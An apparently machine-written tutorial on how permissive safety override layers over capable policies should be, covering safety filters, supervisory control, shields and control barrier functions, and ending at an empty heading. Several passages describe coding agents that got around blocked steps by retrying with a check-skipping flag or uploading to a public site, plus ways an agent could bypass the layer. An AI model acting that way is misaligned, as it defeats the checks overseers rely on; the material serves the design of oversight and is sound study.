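# How permissive an override layer over a capable AI policy should be

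## What an override layer does and what makes it permissive

An override layer checks each action a controller proposes before it takes effect, and blocks or replaces the ones that would lead to disaster. The controller, called a *policy* in machine learning, can be anything that chooses actions to carry out a task, such as a neural network steering a drone, a language model issuing commands on a computer, or a human pilot. The idea developed separately in several fields, so it has several names. Theorists of automated processes call it a supervisor, reinforcement learning researchers call it a shield, roboticists call it a safety filter, and aerospace engineers call it run time assurance.

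In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine g above the Arizona desert, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An override layer, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, saved the pilot's life by rolling the wings level and pulling up. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this incident. It also explains that this arrangement appeals to people who build AI systems because the layer does not depend on how the policy works, so proving the layer safe gets no harder as the policy grows more complex.

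What remains for the designer to settle is how much the layer should let through.

### The car and the wall

Take a car driving straight at a wall. Two numbers describe its state, the distance *d* to the wall and the speed *v*, and its brakes can slow it by at most *b*. The *failure set* is the collection of states that must never occur, which here means the car reaching the wall while still moving. Under full braking the car needs *v/b* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/(2*b*) on the way. It can avoid the wall only while

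*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with brakes that manage 5 m/s², that comes to 40 metres.

If the same car is 30 metres from the wall, still doing 20 m/s, a crash is already certain, because even with the brakes fully on the car hits the wall at 10 m/s. A check that asked only whether a crash had happened would pass it. So some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet are already unsafe. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review that puts the field's methods into one framework, make the same point with a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

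A *safe set* is a set of non-failure states that some choice of actions can keep the system inside forever. A system can have many safe sets. For example, all the states in which the car is parked short of the wall form one, because a parked car can stay parked. However, Hsu and colleagues note that customers may return a robot that never moves. The largest safe set contains every state from which failure is still avoidable. For the car, these are the states where *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*).

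The states that an override layer lets the policy reach make up its *allowed set*, which should itself be a safe set. Suppose a designer writes the rule "never come within 10 metres of the wall" and has the layer step in at 10 metres whatever the speed. At 20 m/s, the layer acts 30 metres too late. Rules about the present state often have this flaw, which is easy to miss because the rules look strict. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) contains a machine-checkable version of the correct rule. Its required distance is the same *v*²/(2*b*) plus terms that account for a moving obstacle and the time between control decisions.

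*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the same definitions to language-model agents. One of its examples is a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living, so the failure set is every balance below that amount. If the account is $100 above it, with an unavoidable $150 bill due on Friday and no income before then, the assistant has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing, like the car at 30 metres.

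### Permissive and conservative layers

A layer is *least restrictive*, or maximally permissive, if it permits every action that any safe override layer could permit. As Hsu and colleagues define it, such a layer passes on a proposed action unchanged if the action keeps the next state inside the largest safe set, even under the worst disturbance the designer has assumed. Otherwise, the layer substitutes an action that does keep the state inside. Assuming for now that the layer reacts instantly, it doesn't interfere with the car travelling at 20 m/s until the wall is 40 metres away, and then it applies full braking.

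A more conservative layer might brake at 60 metres. The 20 metres between the two thresholds are its *margin*, a part of the largest safe set where the layer also overrides the policy, in case the brakes are weaker or the response slower than the designer assumed. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) offers a way to compare two layers by their filter-inactive sets, the states in which each leaves the policy's action alone. At 20 m/s, the permissive layer is inactive beyond 40 metres and the conservative one beyond 60, so they differ only between those distances.

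On an open road, that margin only makes the car start braking one second sooner. Elsewhere, it can prevent the car from doing its task at all. If the layer requires 20 spare metres at every speed, the car can never park at a loading bay 5 metres from the wall, however slowly it approaches. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a merge they could certify as safe on a moderately busy highway.

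The exactly least restrictive layer is mostly a benchmark, because for most robots of practical interest nobody can compute the largest safe set, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. Engineers instead use a smaller set that they can verify, so real layers with a guarantee tend to be somewhat conservative, even when nobody intends it.

### Three forms of override

"Override" covers three different interventions, which Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call masking, replacement and projection.

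Masking removes unsafe actions from the list of options, and the policy picks from the rest. A language-model agent writes its requests freely and has no such list, so the layer instead refuses a request after the agent makes it, and the agent may try another. Both methods only forbid actions, so they work only if doing nothing is safe. If a car is 40 metres from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, forbidding the accelerator doesn't prevent a crash, because the car will hit the obstacle even if it coasts. Pandya and colleagues raise this objection to the guardrails now common on AI agents, most of which can only refuse. They argue that an agent can cause an accident by declining to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at speed.

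Replacement substitutes a *fallback*, either a single action or a whole controller, when the policy's action fails the check. For the car, the fallback is full braking. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) gives the standard rule, which uses a number called the value function. For the car this is *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), the distance it would have to spare if it braked fully from now on. The policy's action goes through while this number is positive, and the fallback takes over when it reaches zero. The largest safe set therefore depends on the best fallback available. With a fallback that brakes at only half strength, the layer would have to intervene at 80 metres.

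Projection picks the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Suppose the layer checks the car ten times a second, and at 41 metres and 20 m/s the policy proposes to coast. A tenth of a second later the car would be 39 metres away at the same speed, too close to stop in time. Replacement would command the full 5 m/s² of braking. Projection would command about 2.5, the gentlest braking that still leaves the car inside the safe set at the next check. But the car would then be exactly on the edge of the safe set and would need full braking to stay in it, so an override layer that has to be smooth as well as safe must intervene earlier.

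Projection also needs a measure of how close two actions are. Braking forces have such a measure, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that discrete actions may not. For example, it is hard to say which safe action is closest to deleting a production database. Override layers for software agents mostly forbid or replace actions rather than project them.

### Needless overrides and missed dangers

An override layer can make two kinds of error: it can intervene when no failure would have occurred (a *needless override*), or fail to intervene when one would have (a *missed danger*). With a perfect model of the car and perfect sensors, the layer that brakes at 40 metres makes neither error. Without them, a designer who reduces one kind of error usually increases the other.

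An override layer that must prove an action safe before passing it is designed to err toward caution. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish the actions that are safe from the smaller set that a verifier can prove safe. A sound verifier never passes a dangerous action, provided its model covers the real system, but it will reject some safe actions because it cannot prove them safe.

Whether a missed danger or a false alarm matters more depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors with fighter jets. A lift that fails to notice a person in the doorway is unacceptable, while one that reopens its doors for no reason is a minor annoyance. In the jet, a false alarm is itself a safety problem because it can lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection. One pilot told researchers that a single unwarranted pull-up would probably be enough.

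Override layers for language-model agents rely on judgement more than proof, and the trade-off between needless blocks and missed dangers can be measured directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews a coding agent's actions before they run. A fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions, needless blocks fell to 0.4% and missed dangers rose to 17%. The figures for missed dangers are imprecise because they rest on only 52 recorded cases, but the direction of the change is clear enough.

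Needless overrides also add up over a task. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails on agents that carry out physical tasks, and found that the share of safe tasks an agent completed closely tracked the guardrail's false-alarm rate. With no guardrail, the agent completed 61.87% of them. When a guardrail called EMBGuard checked the agent's plans from text alone, the false-alarm rate was 26.76% and completion fell to 45.15%. Showing EMBGuard the agent's camera view cut false alarms to 18.12% and raised completion to 50.67%, but also let more attacks through.

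### Why a capable policy sharpens the choice

Overriding a poor policy does little harm, since whatever the layer does instead is probably an improvement. As the policy gets better, a larger share of the actions the layer stops are good ones. At Anthropic's error rates, if one in twenty of a clumsy agent's actions is dangerous, the layer rightly blocks about 415 of 10,000 actions and needlessly blocks 38. If a much better agent takes one dangerous action in a thousand, the layer, with the same error rates, rightly blocks about 8 of 10,000 and needlessly blocks 40, so five in six of its blocks are mistakes.

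Real agents may already be closer to the second case. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Anthropic suspects that many of them approve requests by reflex, which weakens this evidence.

Although the argument so far favours permissiveness, a capable policy is also better at finding whatever the layer leaves open. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent whose deployment command failed a preliminary check and which then retried with a flag that skips the check. Another agent could not upload a report to an internal drive and turned to a public code-sharing site instead, at which point the classifier stopped it. Each agent had a task to finish and its first route was blocked, which is enough to explain its behaviour without malice. In the car example, a policy rewarded for arriving early has an incentive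 to hold 20 m/s down to the 40-metre line and leave the braking to the layer, since optimisers tend to end up at whatever limit binds them. A mediocre policy might reach that line once in a hundred trips, but a good one could reach it on every trip, which makes it much more important that 40 metres is the right distance.

There is still a serious argument for the least restrictive layer. Hsu and colleagues show that if such a layer is perfect, engineers can design the policy without considering safety, design the layer without knowing the task, and still get the best performance any safe system could achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for policies that learn by trial and error, and recommends using the most permissive filter available.

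*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) describes a layer that checks the requests of a language-model agent. After a refusal, the agent may propose something else, which takes another run of the model. Gu and Zhu call the total of these extra runs over the whole task the layer's *intrusiveness*. A layer that refuses as little as possible at each step can let the agent reach situations where it makes one refused request after another, while a stricter layer would have blocked that path at the start. Gu and Zhu prove that there is no limit to how much more intrusive the permissive layer can be. "Intervenes least" can therefore mean least at each step or least over the whole task, and the two can call for different layers. A designer must still decide whether either one is the best layer to put over a capable policy.

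## Computing the least restrictive supervisor for discrete actions

When a task consists of separate steps, such as approving a software release and then starting it, an engineer can often compute the least restrictive override layer exactly. The method comes from supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham introduced in 1982 for systems such as factories, traffic networks and databases. The theory's term for the override layer is *supervisor*.

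### Events, strings and supervisors

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a system by the order of its events and ignores their exact times. One of its examples is a machine that can start a job, finish it, break down while working and come back from repair. A *string* is an ordered list of such events, such as "start, finish, start, break down". The set *L* contains every string that can physically occur, including unfinished ones. It contains "start" but not "finish, start", because an idle machine has nothing to finish.

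Some strings complete a task, which for the machine means leaving it idle again. A system is *nonblocking* if every string in *L* can be extended to one that completes a task.

An event is *controllable* if the supervisor can prevent it, as with the start of a job, and *uncontrollable* if it cannot, as with a breakdown or the loss of a data packet. In Gu and Zhu's layer for language-model agents, the agent's tool calls and messages are controllable, while tool results, human decisions and incidents are not.

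A supervisor is a rule that takes the string of events so far and lists the events that may come next. The list must include every uncontrollable event. A supervisor can disable controllable events, but it cannot make any event happen. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) explain in their short history of the field, *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, that theorists adopted the name to distinguish this "disabling agent" from an ordinary controller, which forces things to happen.

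This is the same as masking, so it too works only if doing nothing is safe. A timed version of the theory avoids this limitation by treating each tick of a clock as an event. Certain events, called forcible, can preempt the tick, so the supervisor of a moving car can force the brakes on before any more time passes.

### Which rules a supervisor can enforce

Suppose a designer writes down the set *K* of strings to permit, including the unfinished beginnings of every string in it. Ramadge and Wonham call *K* *controllable* if, for every string *s* in *K* and every uncontrollable event *u*,

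if *su* is in *L*, then *su* is in *K*,

where *su* means *s* followed by *u*. In words, a permitted string followed by an uncontrollable event that could really happen must still be a permitted string. A supervisor that permits exactly the strings in *K* exists if and only if *K* meets this condition (and is not empty).

Many sensible rules fail this condition. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two machines put finished parts into a buffer and a third takes them out. The designer wants the buffer never to overflow. If the buffer is full while one of the feeder machines is still working, the rule permits this because nothing has overflowed yet. But the supervisor cannot stop the machine from delivering its part when it finishes, so the situation resembles the car 30 metres from the wall.

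The supervisor therefore has to act at the start of the job, the last event it can refuse. Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor subtracts the number of working feeder machines from the number of empty slots and refuses any new start when the result is zero. If the buffer has one empty slot and one machine is working, the other machine must wait, even though there is room for a part. The wait will have been unnecessary if the working machine breaks down and discards its part, but the supervisor can't count on a breakdown.

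### Why there is a single best supervisor

If *K* is not controllable, the designer has to use a controllable subset of it, and there may be many. The union of any two such subsets, *K*₁ and *K*₂, is also controllable. Any string *s* in the union belongs to at least one of them, say *K*₁. If an uncontrollable event *u* can follow *s*, then *su* is in *K*₁, because *K*₁ is controllable, and so *su* is also in the union.

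The argument works for any number of sets, so the union of all the controllable parts of *K* is controllable, and no controllable part of *K* is larger. Ramadge and Wonham call this union the *supremal controllable sublanguage* of *K*, and the supervisor that enforces it is the least restrictive one.

The best safe supervisor permits everything that any safe supervisor permits, so the designer never has to forbid one safe behavior in order to permit another. The two engineers therefore don't have to choose between their supervisors. However, the largest controllable part of *K* may be empty, in which case no supervisor can enforce the rule. Ramadge and Wonham also warn that control problems in general should not be expected to have a best solution. Their own theory loses this property in some extensions that allow for communication delays or simultaneous events.

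### The algorithm

To compute the supervisor, an engineer lists the states of the system together with whatever the rule needs to keep track of, such as the number of parts in the buffer. The procedure then deletes states until it has nothing left to delete:

1. Delete every failure state.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state, and repeat this until no such state remains.
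3. Delete every state from which the system can no longer complete its task without passing through a deleted state.
4. If step 3 deleted anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Steps 1 and 2 leave the largest safe set. Step 3 is needed because a supervisor that refuses everything may be safe but never finish anything. The procedure then returns to step 2 because an uncontrollable event may lead from a remaining state into one that step 3 has just deleted.

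The finished supervisor permits a controllable event exactly when the event leads to a surviving state. If the starting state has not survived, no supervisor can be both safe and nonblocking. For a system with *m* states and a rule that needs *n* states, Ramadge and Wonham's version of the algorithm takes at most *mn* rounds, and its running time grows no faster than *m*²*n*². The engineer runs it once, before deployment, and the supervisor then checks each action by looking it up in a table.

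The result is least restrictive at each step, but not necessarily over a whole task in which the agent keeps retrying after refusals.

### The cat and the mouse

Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the theory with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, numbered 0 to 4. Each animal has its own doors, nearly all of them one-way.

| Animal | Starts in | Doors |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | room 2 | 0→1, 1→2, 2→0, 0→3, 3→4, 4→0, and 1↔3 |
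| Mouse | room 4 | 0→2, 2→1, 1→0, 0→4, 4→3, 3→0 |

The supervisor can shut every door except the cat's two-way door between rooms 1 and 3, which always stays open. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. Within those limits, they should have as much freedom as possible.

There are 25 ways to place the two animals. Step 1 deletes the 5 in which they share a room, which leaves 20. Step 2 deletes the 2 in which one animal is in room 1 and the other is in room 3, because the door between those rooms never shuts and nothing can stop the cat from reaching the mouse. This leaves 18.

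Step 3 deletes 9 of the 18 placements left because the animals cannot get home from them. In one of these, the cat is in room 0 and the mouse is in room 3. The cat could go to room 3, where the mouse is, or to room 1, from which it can reach room 3 through the open door. The mouse's only exit leads to room 0, where the cat is. The supervisor must therefore keep the doors out of both rooms shut, which is safe but leaves both animals permanently away from home. The open door does not lead from any of the 9 remaining placements to a deleted one, so the algorithm stops.

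Only 6 of the 9 states are reachable from the start. When the cat is in room 2 and the mouse is in room 4, the supervisor lets either leave. Once the cat has left room 2, the mouse must stay in room 4 while the cat may move among rooms 0, 1 and 3. Once the mouse has left room 4, the cat must stay in room 2, and the mouse may use rooms 0, 3 and 4.

Without step 3, the animals could reach exactly one more placement, with the cat in room 0 and the mouse in room 3. A supervisor that checked only for collisions would let them get there in one move each, and could then never let either move again.

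### When the supervisor misses events

So far the supervisor has observed every event. Suppose instead that two programs can each write once to the same file, and that the file becomes corrupt if both do. The supervisor can revoke either program's permission, but it can't observe the writes. If it could, it would let whichever program came first go ahead and then block the other. Since it can't, the most it can safely do is leave permission with one program, chosen in advance. Neither choice can be made less restrictive, because permitting both programs to write is unsafe. There is therefore no single least restrictive supervisor, and the designer has to choose which program to favour.

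*Observability* fails in this example. If two strings look identical to the supervisor, it has to treat them identically, so *K* must never require it to permit an event after one and forbid the same event after the other. *Maximally Permissive Coordination Supervisory Control* (Komenda, Masopust and van Schuppen, 2014) states that a nonblocking supervisor exists if and only if *K* is controllable, observable and consistent with which strings count as complete. Unions of controllable sets are controllable, but unions of observable sets need not be observable, so the argument for a single best supervisor fails.

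Theorists can restore a unique best solution by requiring a stronger condition than observability. The oldest such condition, *normality*, in effect lets the supervisor disable only events that it can observe. Ramadge and Wonham apply it to two vehicles on a one-way track of four sections, where one movement is undetected. The resulting supervisor holds the second vehicle at the station until the first has entered the last section. Wonham and colleagues point out that normality may permit nothing at all, even where a workable supervisor exists. They favour relative observability, a milder condition from 2015 that generally permits more and still gives a unique solution. With either condition, the designer gives up some permissiveness to have a single best solution to compute.

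Missing events also make the computation harder. An algorithm can quickly check whether a given *K* is observable, but constructing the supervisor that enforces *K* can take exponentially long unless P = NP.

### Too many states

A running time of *m*²*n*² can be long in practice because *m* counts the states of the whole system. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have 5¹⁰ states, or about ten million. Each additional machine multiplies that number by five. A car's distance and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list all its states, and engineers need other methods.

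One response is to store the states as compressed logical formulas instead of a list. Engineers have used techniques like this to design a supervisor for the patient table of an MRI scanner, a system with more than 6 billion states. But in 2018 Wonham and colleagues could still report only a few realistic industrial uses, which they blamed on control engineers' lack of experience and, more seriously, a lack of industrial-strength software.

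Another response is to build a separate small supervisor for each rule. The factory with the buffer has four rules: the buffer must not overflow, the third machine must not take parts from an empty buffer, the feeder machines are repaired in the order they broke down, and the third machine has priority for repair. A single supervisor for all four has 96 states and 302 transitions. Ramadge and Wonham replace it with a few simple counters and checks running in parallel, each of which can veto an event. In this case, the combination permits exactly what the single supervisor permits.

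Combining two supervisors can prevent any work from starting. Suppose one requires the tests to run before the security scan, and another requires the scan to run before the tests. Either one alone lets the work finish, but together they block both steps. Ramadge and Wonham call two sets of strings *nonconflicting* if every beginning they share leads to a completed string they also share. When the sets conflict, two nonblocking supervisors combine into one that blocks.

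Most conflicts are harder to spot than this one. Wonham and colleagues note that guaranteeing there are none can take as much computation as building the single large supervisor. Komenda and colleagues propose a compromise in which a coordinator handles the events that the subsystems share and local supervisors handle the rest. They prove conditions under which this arrangement is as permissive as possible.

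### Deadlock and resource allocation

Computing the least restrictive supervisor can be hard even when every event is observable and controllable. Suppose several jobs share a set of machines, and each job needs certain machines in a certain order. If one job holds machine A and is waiting for machine B, while another holds B and is waiting for A, neither will ever finish. A supervisor can prevent such deadlocks by delaying some requests. The least restrictive one delays a request only if granting it would make a deadlock unavoidable.

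Nazeem and Reveliotis explain in *A practical approach for maximally permissive liveness-enforcing supervision* that computing this supervisor is NP-hard for most classes of these systems, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. This is consistent with the running time given above, which is polynomial in the number of states, because a short list of jobs and machines can describe a system with an enormous number of states.

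Engineers have often settled for stricter supervisors that are quick to compute. Nazeem and Reveliotis object that a long calculation before deployment is tolerable as long as each decision afterwards is fast. They run the full algorithm once and then compress the resulting table. If a group of jobs can all finish, they can still all finish after one of them leaves, so the supervisor needs to store only a small part of the table and can work out the rest. In their experiments, this made the least restrictive supervisor practical for systems with very large numbers of states.

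### Shields, which may substitute actions

A supervisor that refuses an event waits for a different one, but some systems can't wait. A traffic-light controller, for example, has to show some combination of lights at every moment, so an override layer that rejects one combination must supply another. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) designed override layers for this kind of hardware and called them *shields*. Their shield corrects an output immediately and cannot halt or delay the system.

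Their example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may pass from one road to the other only after both have had red. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller outputs green for both roads. The shield can give the highway red, or it can give both roads red. Changing only the highway light is the smaller correction, but it can lead to more corrections later. If the controller next outputs green for the highway alone, green would pass directly from one road to the other, so the shield would have to correct the output again. If the shield had given both roads red the first time, it could have let this second output through.

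Bloem and colleagues' shield cannot determine which of the two permitted outputs was intended, so it tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. After a violation, it may deviate from the controller for at most *k* consecutive steps. If a second violation occurs during that time, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviation from the controller's outputs.

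The calculation for shields is close to Ramadge and Wonham's. Designers of shields treat the problem as a game in which the environment moves first, the system responds, and the system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The states from which the system can always win are those that remain after steps 1 and 2 of the algorithm. The game has no equivalent of step 3, so a shield may let a policy enter a safe state from which it can never finish its task.

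Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to policies that learn by trial and error. Their *preemptive* shield masks unsafe actions, much as a supervisor does, while their *post-posed* shield replaces an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds a post-posed shield from a preemptive one by picking a single action from its list of safe actions. The theory determines only which actions are permissible, so the designer still has to decide which of them to substitute.

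The method of Alshiekh and colleagues does not need a complete model of the policy's surroundings. A coarse model is enough if it errs on the side of caution, though this again makes the shield less permissive. When outcomes are partly random, the designer also has to decide how much risk to accept. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes the risk of every action in every state of a small simulated world and masks the actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. In one of these worlds, the agent has to cross slippery ground near lava. The tests used thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and the threshold determined how far from the lava the agent had to stay. A shield like this can be the least restrictive one only for a given level of risk.

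### A release agent that could not release

Gu and Zhu applied the algorithm to an agent that publishes software. The agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, asks a human for approval and starts a rollout. An incident may freeze all releases at any time. A failure state is one in which a release has gone live during a freeze. Gu and Zhu computed the least restrictive supervisor for five versions of this workflow.

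| Version of the workflow | States in total | Can avoid failure | Can also finish | Reached under the supervisor | Can it deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor can stop a started rollout from completing | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | no |
| Same, and the agent can abort a rollout | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | no |
| Same, and freezes can end | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | yes |
| Same, but a started rollout completes by itself | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | no |
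| A started rollout completes by itself, but publishing is a separate step | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | yes |

In the first two versions, a freeze never ends. An incident can follow any approval, which makes the approval useless and leaves the task impossible to finish. The supervisor can avoid this only by preventing the human from approving anything. Once freezes can end, the problem disappears and the agent can deploy.

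The third version, however, wrongly assumes that the override layer can stop a started rollout from completing. The deployment infrastructure completes the rollout without further action by the agent, so there is no action for the override layer to refuse. The fourth version corrects this by making completion uncontrollable. An incident can now occur during any rollout and the rollout can still complete, and the supervisor can prevent neither event. Every state with a rollout under way is therefore unsafe, so no safe supervisor permits a deployment.

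The 20 states that remain in the fourth version are still too many, because keeping them requires the supervisor to be able to block human approval. Approvals and test verdicts should also count as uncontrollable, which leaves only the 6 states in which the task is already over. The starting state is not one of them, so no supervisor is both safe and nonblocking.

To fix this, Gu and Zhu change the workflow and keep the same algorithm. In the fifth version, the rollout only prepares the release, and the agent needs a separate publish step to make it live. The supervisor can refuse that step during a freeze and permit it afterwards. Of the 32 states, 30 stay allowed, and the other 2 are the failure states. Publishing during a freeze is the only possible action the supervisor refuses.

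The extra checkpoint makes the override layer far more permissive, because the supervisor no longer has to block an early step when it can still block a later one. The same is true of the factory buffer. If a finished part could wait outside a full buffer, both machines could start at any time. If the least restrictive supervisor permits very little, the designer should therefore check which steps the layer can still block, and whether the system could have another such step near the end.

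The third and fourth versions have the same states and events, and differ only in whether the supervisor can control completion. A designer who got that wrong would have a valid safety proof for the supervisor, but a release would still go live during a freeze.

### From the model to the running system

All of these guarantees concern a model. Gu and Zhu prove that safety carries over to the running system under four assumptions, and they show how a system can fail if it violates any one of them:

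- The model starts in a state that matches reality. If it doesn't, it may for example contain an approval that no human gave.
- Whenever the running system takes a step, the model takes the matching step. This fails if the layer mistakes a command that deletes the production database for one that deletes the staging copy.
- Every state that the model counts as safe really is safe. This fails if the designer left leaked credentials off the list of failures.
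- Nothing bypasses the layer. This fails if the agent calls the deployment service directly from a shell, or if an incident freezes releases and the layer never hears of it.

When writing the model, the designer has to make sure the first and third assumptions hold. The second depends on the software that translates an agent's requests into events of the model, which Gu and Zhu consider the most error-prone part.

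Half of the fourth assumption is easy to meet. An engineer can stop the agent from going around the layer by running the agent in a sandbox and keeping the credentials for its tools out of its reach. The other half is hard because no sandbox can make the outside world report its incidents. The layer halts and calls a human if it receives a report that fits nothing in the model, but it can't respond to an incident that nobody reports. This is the problem of missed events again, though here a designer can at least partly fix it by adding a query. Gu and Zhu suggest that the layer should check whether a freeze is in force before it lets any release through.

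Gu and Zhu also ran a simulation in which injected instructions told the agent to deploy at once, with 10,000 runs at each injection rate. No unauthorised deployment got past their layer. A simulated classifier let some through even without injections, because it blocked only injected requests and the agent sometimes asked to deploy too early on its own. The agent was a script rather than a language model, which weakens this evidence. The workflow itself also rules out starting a rollout without approval, so the layer would have scored the same with any supervisor, and the result is little evidence about the one they computed.

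Even if all four assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only which actions happen, in what order and how often. If a human approves a patch that contains a backdoor, the layer will let the agent publish it.

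## Limiting how fast a continuous system may approach the edge

Nobody can list every state of a system such as a moving car, so engineers describe the set of allowed states with a function *h* of the state *x*. The function is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The override layer, or filter, has to keep *h*(*x*) ≥ 0.

### The barrier condition

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, gave the rule its standard form:

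d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly near it, and not at all at the edge. If every state in the allowed set has at least one available action that meets this condition, *h* is a *control barrier function*.

An older rule required d*h*/d*t* ≥ 0 everywhere. That also keeps the system inside, but it would stop a car from moving any closer to a wall, even from a kilometre away. Nagumo's theorem shows that requiring d*h*/d*t* ≥ 0 only at the edge is enough. However, a filter that uses only this requirement leaves the policy free until the last instant and then corrects it abruptly. As Ames and colleagues point out, the command may then chatter, flipping rapidly between the policy's action and the correction. The barrier condition avoids both problems.

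To see why it keeps the system inside, take the simplest choice of α, which multiplies *h* by a constant, also written α. The condition becomes d*h*/d*t* + α*h* ≥ 0. Multiplying by *e*^(α*t*) turns the left side into the rate of change of *h*·*e*^(α*t*), so that product never falls, and therefore

*h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)·*e*^(−α*t*).

*Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same bound. A system that starts inside can keep approaching the edge but can't cross it. If an error puts the system outside, *h* is negative, so the right side of the condition is positive and *h* has to rise again.

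### A worked case in one dimension

Suppose a machine's distance *x* to the edge changes at exactly the commanded speed *u*, so that d*x*/d*t* = *u*. With *h* = *x*, the barrier condition is

*u* ≥ −α*x*.

The policy always commands −1 m/s, straight at the edge. The filter allows this while α*x* is at least 1, so it starts to act 1/α metres from the edge. From there it holds the machine to a speed of α*x*, which shrinks with the distance.

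| α (per second) | Filter starts to act at | Fastest approach allowed at 0.25 m | Time from 2 m to 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 m | 0.125 m/s | 6.0 s |
| 2 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 2.3 s |
| no limit | the edge | any speed | 1.9 s |

The allowed set is *x* ≥ 0 in every row, so α does not change which states the policy may reach. It changes how permissive the filter is by changing the filter-inactive set, the states where the filter does not alter the policy's actions.

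The filter in the last row is the least restrictive. It lets the machine run at full speed to the edge and stops it there, which works only because this machine can stop instantly. A smaller α slows the approach so that the machine arrives more gently. Under any α, though, a policy that always commands −1 m/s will still get arbitrarily close to the edge. In more complicated systems, the filter can also create new resting points at the edge, which *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) covers.

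Real filters check the policy at intervals. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial, give the condition for that case. If α again only multiplies by a constant, now written γ, it reads

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·*h*(now), with γ between 0 and 1.

Each step may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining distance to the edge. With ten checks a second, the policy in the example would move 0.1 metres per step without a filter. As before, a filter with γ = 0.05 therefore starts to act 2 metres from the edge, and one with γ = 0.2 starts at 0.5 metres. With γ = 1, the filter requires only that the next state be inside the set.

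The upper limit on γ matters because a filter that checks too rarely for its α is unsafe. With α = 2 and one check per second, the continuous rule lets a machine 0.4 metres from the edge move towards it at 0.8 m/s, so by the next check it can be 0.4 metres past the edge.

### Changing the command as little as possible

The barrier condition usually leaves many actions open, and the filter has to pick one. The usual choice is the action closest to what the policy commanded, which is the projection that Krasowski and colleagues describe. In the systems that Ames and colleagues study, the command enters the rate of change of *h* linearly:

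d*h*/d*t* = *r* + *q*·*u*,

where *r* is how fast *h* would change under a zero command, and *q* measures how strongly each part of the command affects *h*. Both depend on the state. If the policy commands *u*ₚ, the filter solves

minimise |*u* − *u*ₚ|² subject to *r* + *q*·*u* ≥ −α*h*.

This is a *quadratic program*, a kind of problem that computers solve very fast. Engineers had already run controllers of this form at 200 to 1,000 updates a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars when Ames and colleagues wrote. With a single condition there is no need to search for the answer. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, write out the solution to a program of this kind, which here is

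*u* = *u*ₚ + max(0, (−α*h* − *r* − *q*·*u*ₚ) / |*q*|²)·*q*.

The numerator is how far the policy's command falls short of the condition. If the command already meets the condition, the maximum is zero and the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the filter pushes the command in the direction that raises *h* fastest, just far enough to meet the condition. In the one-dimensional case, *r* = 0 and *q* = 1, and the formula reduces to the larger of *u*ₚ and −α*x*.

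The formula also shows that a barrier filter's correction grows without limit as *q* approaches zero, because the command then barely affects *h*. No real motor or brake can deliver a correction that large.

Ames and colleagues also include the task in the program. In their cruise-control example, a car should hold a set speed and must keep a safe distance from the car in front. The program can relax the speed target, with a penalty, but never the distance. When a program has several safety conditions, there may be no action that satisfies all of them, even if each can be satisfied separately. Ong and colleagues describe this as an open research topic. The problem resembles that of the two supervisors that each let the work finish but together block it.

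### Finding a valid *h*

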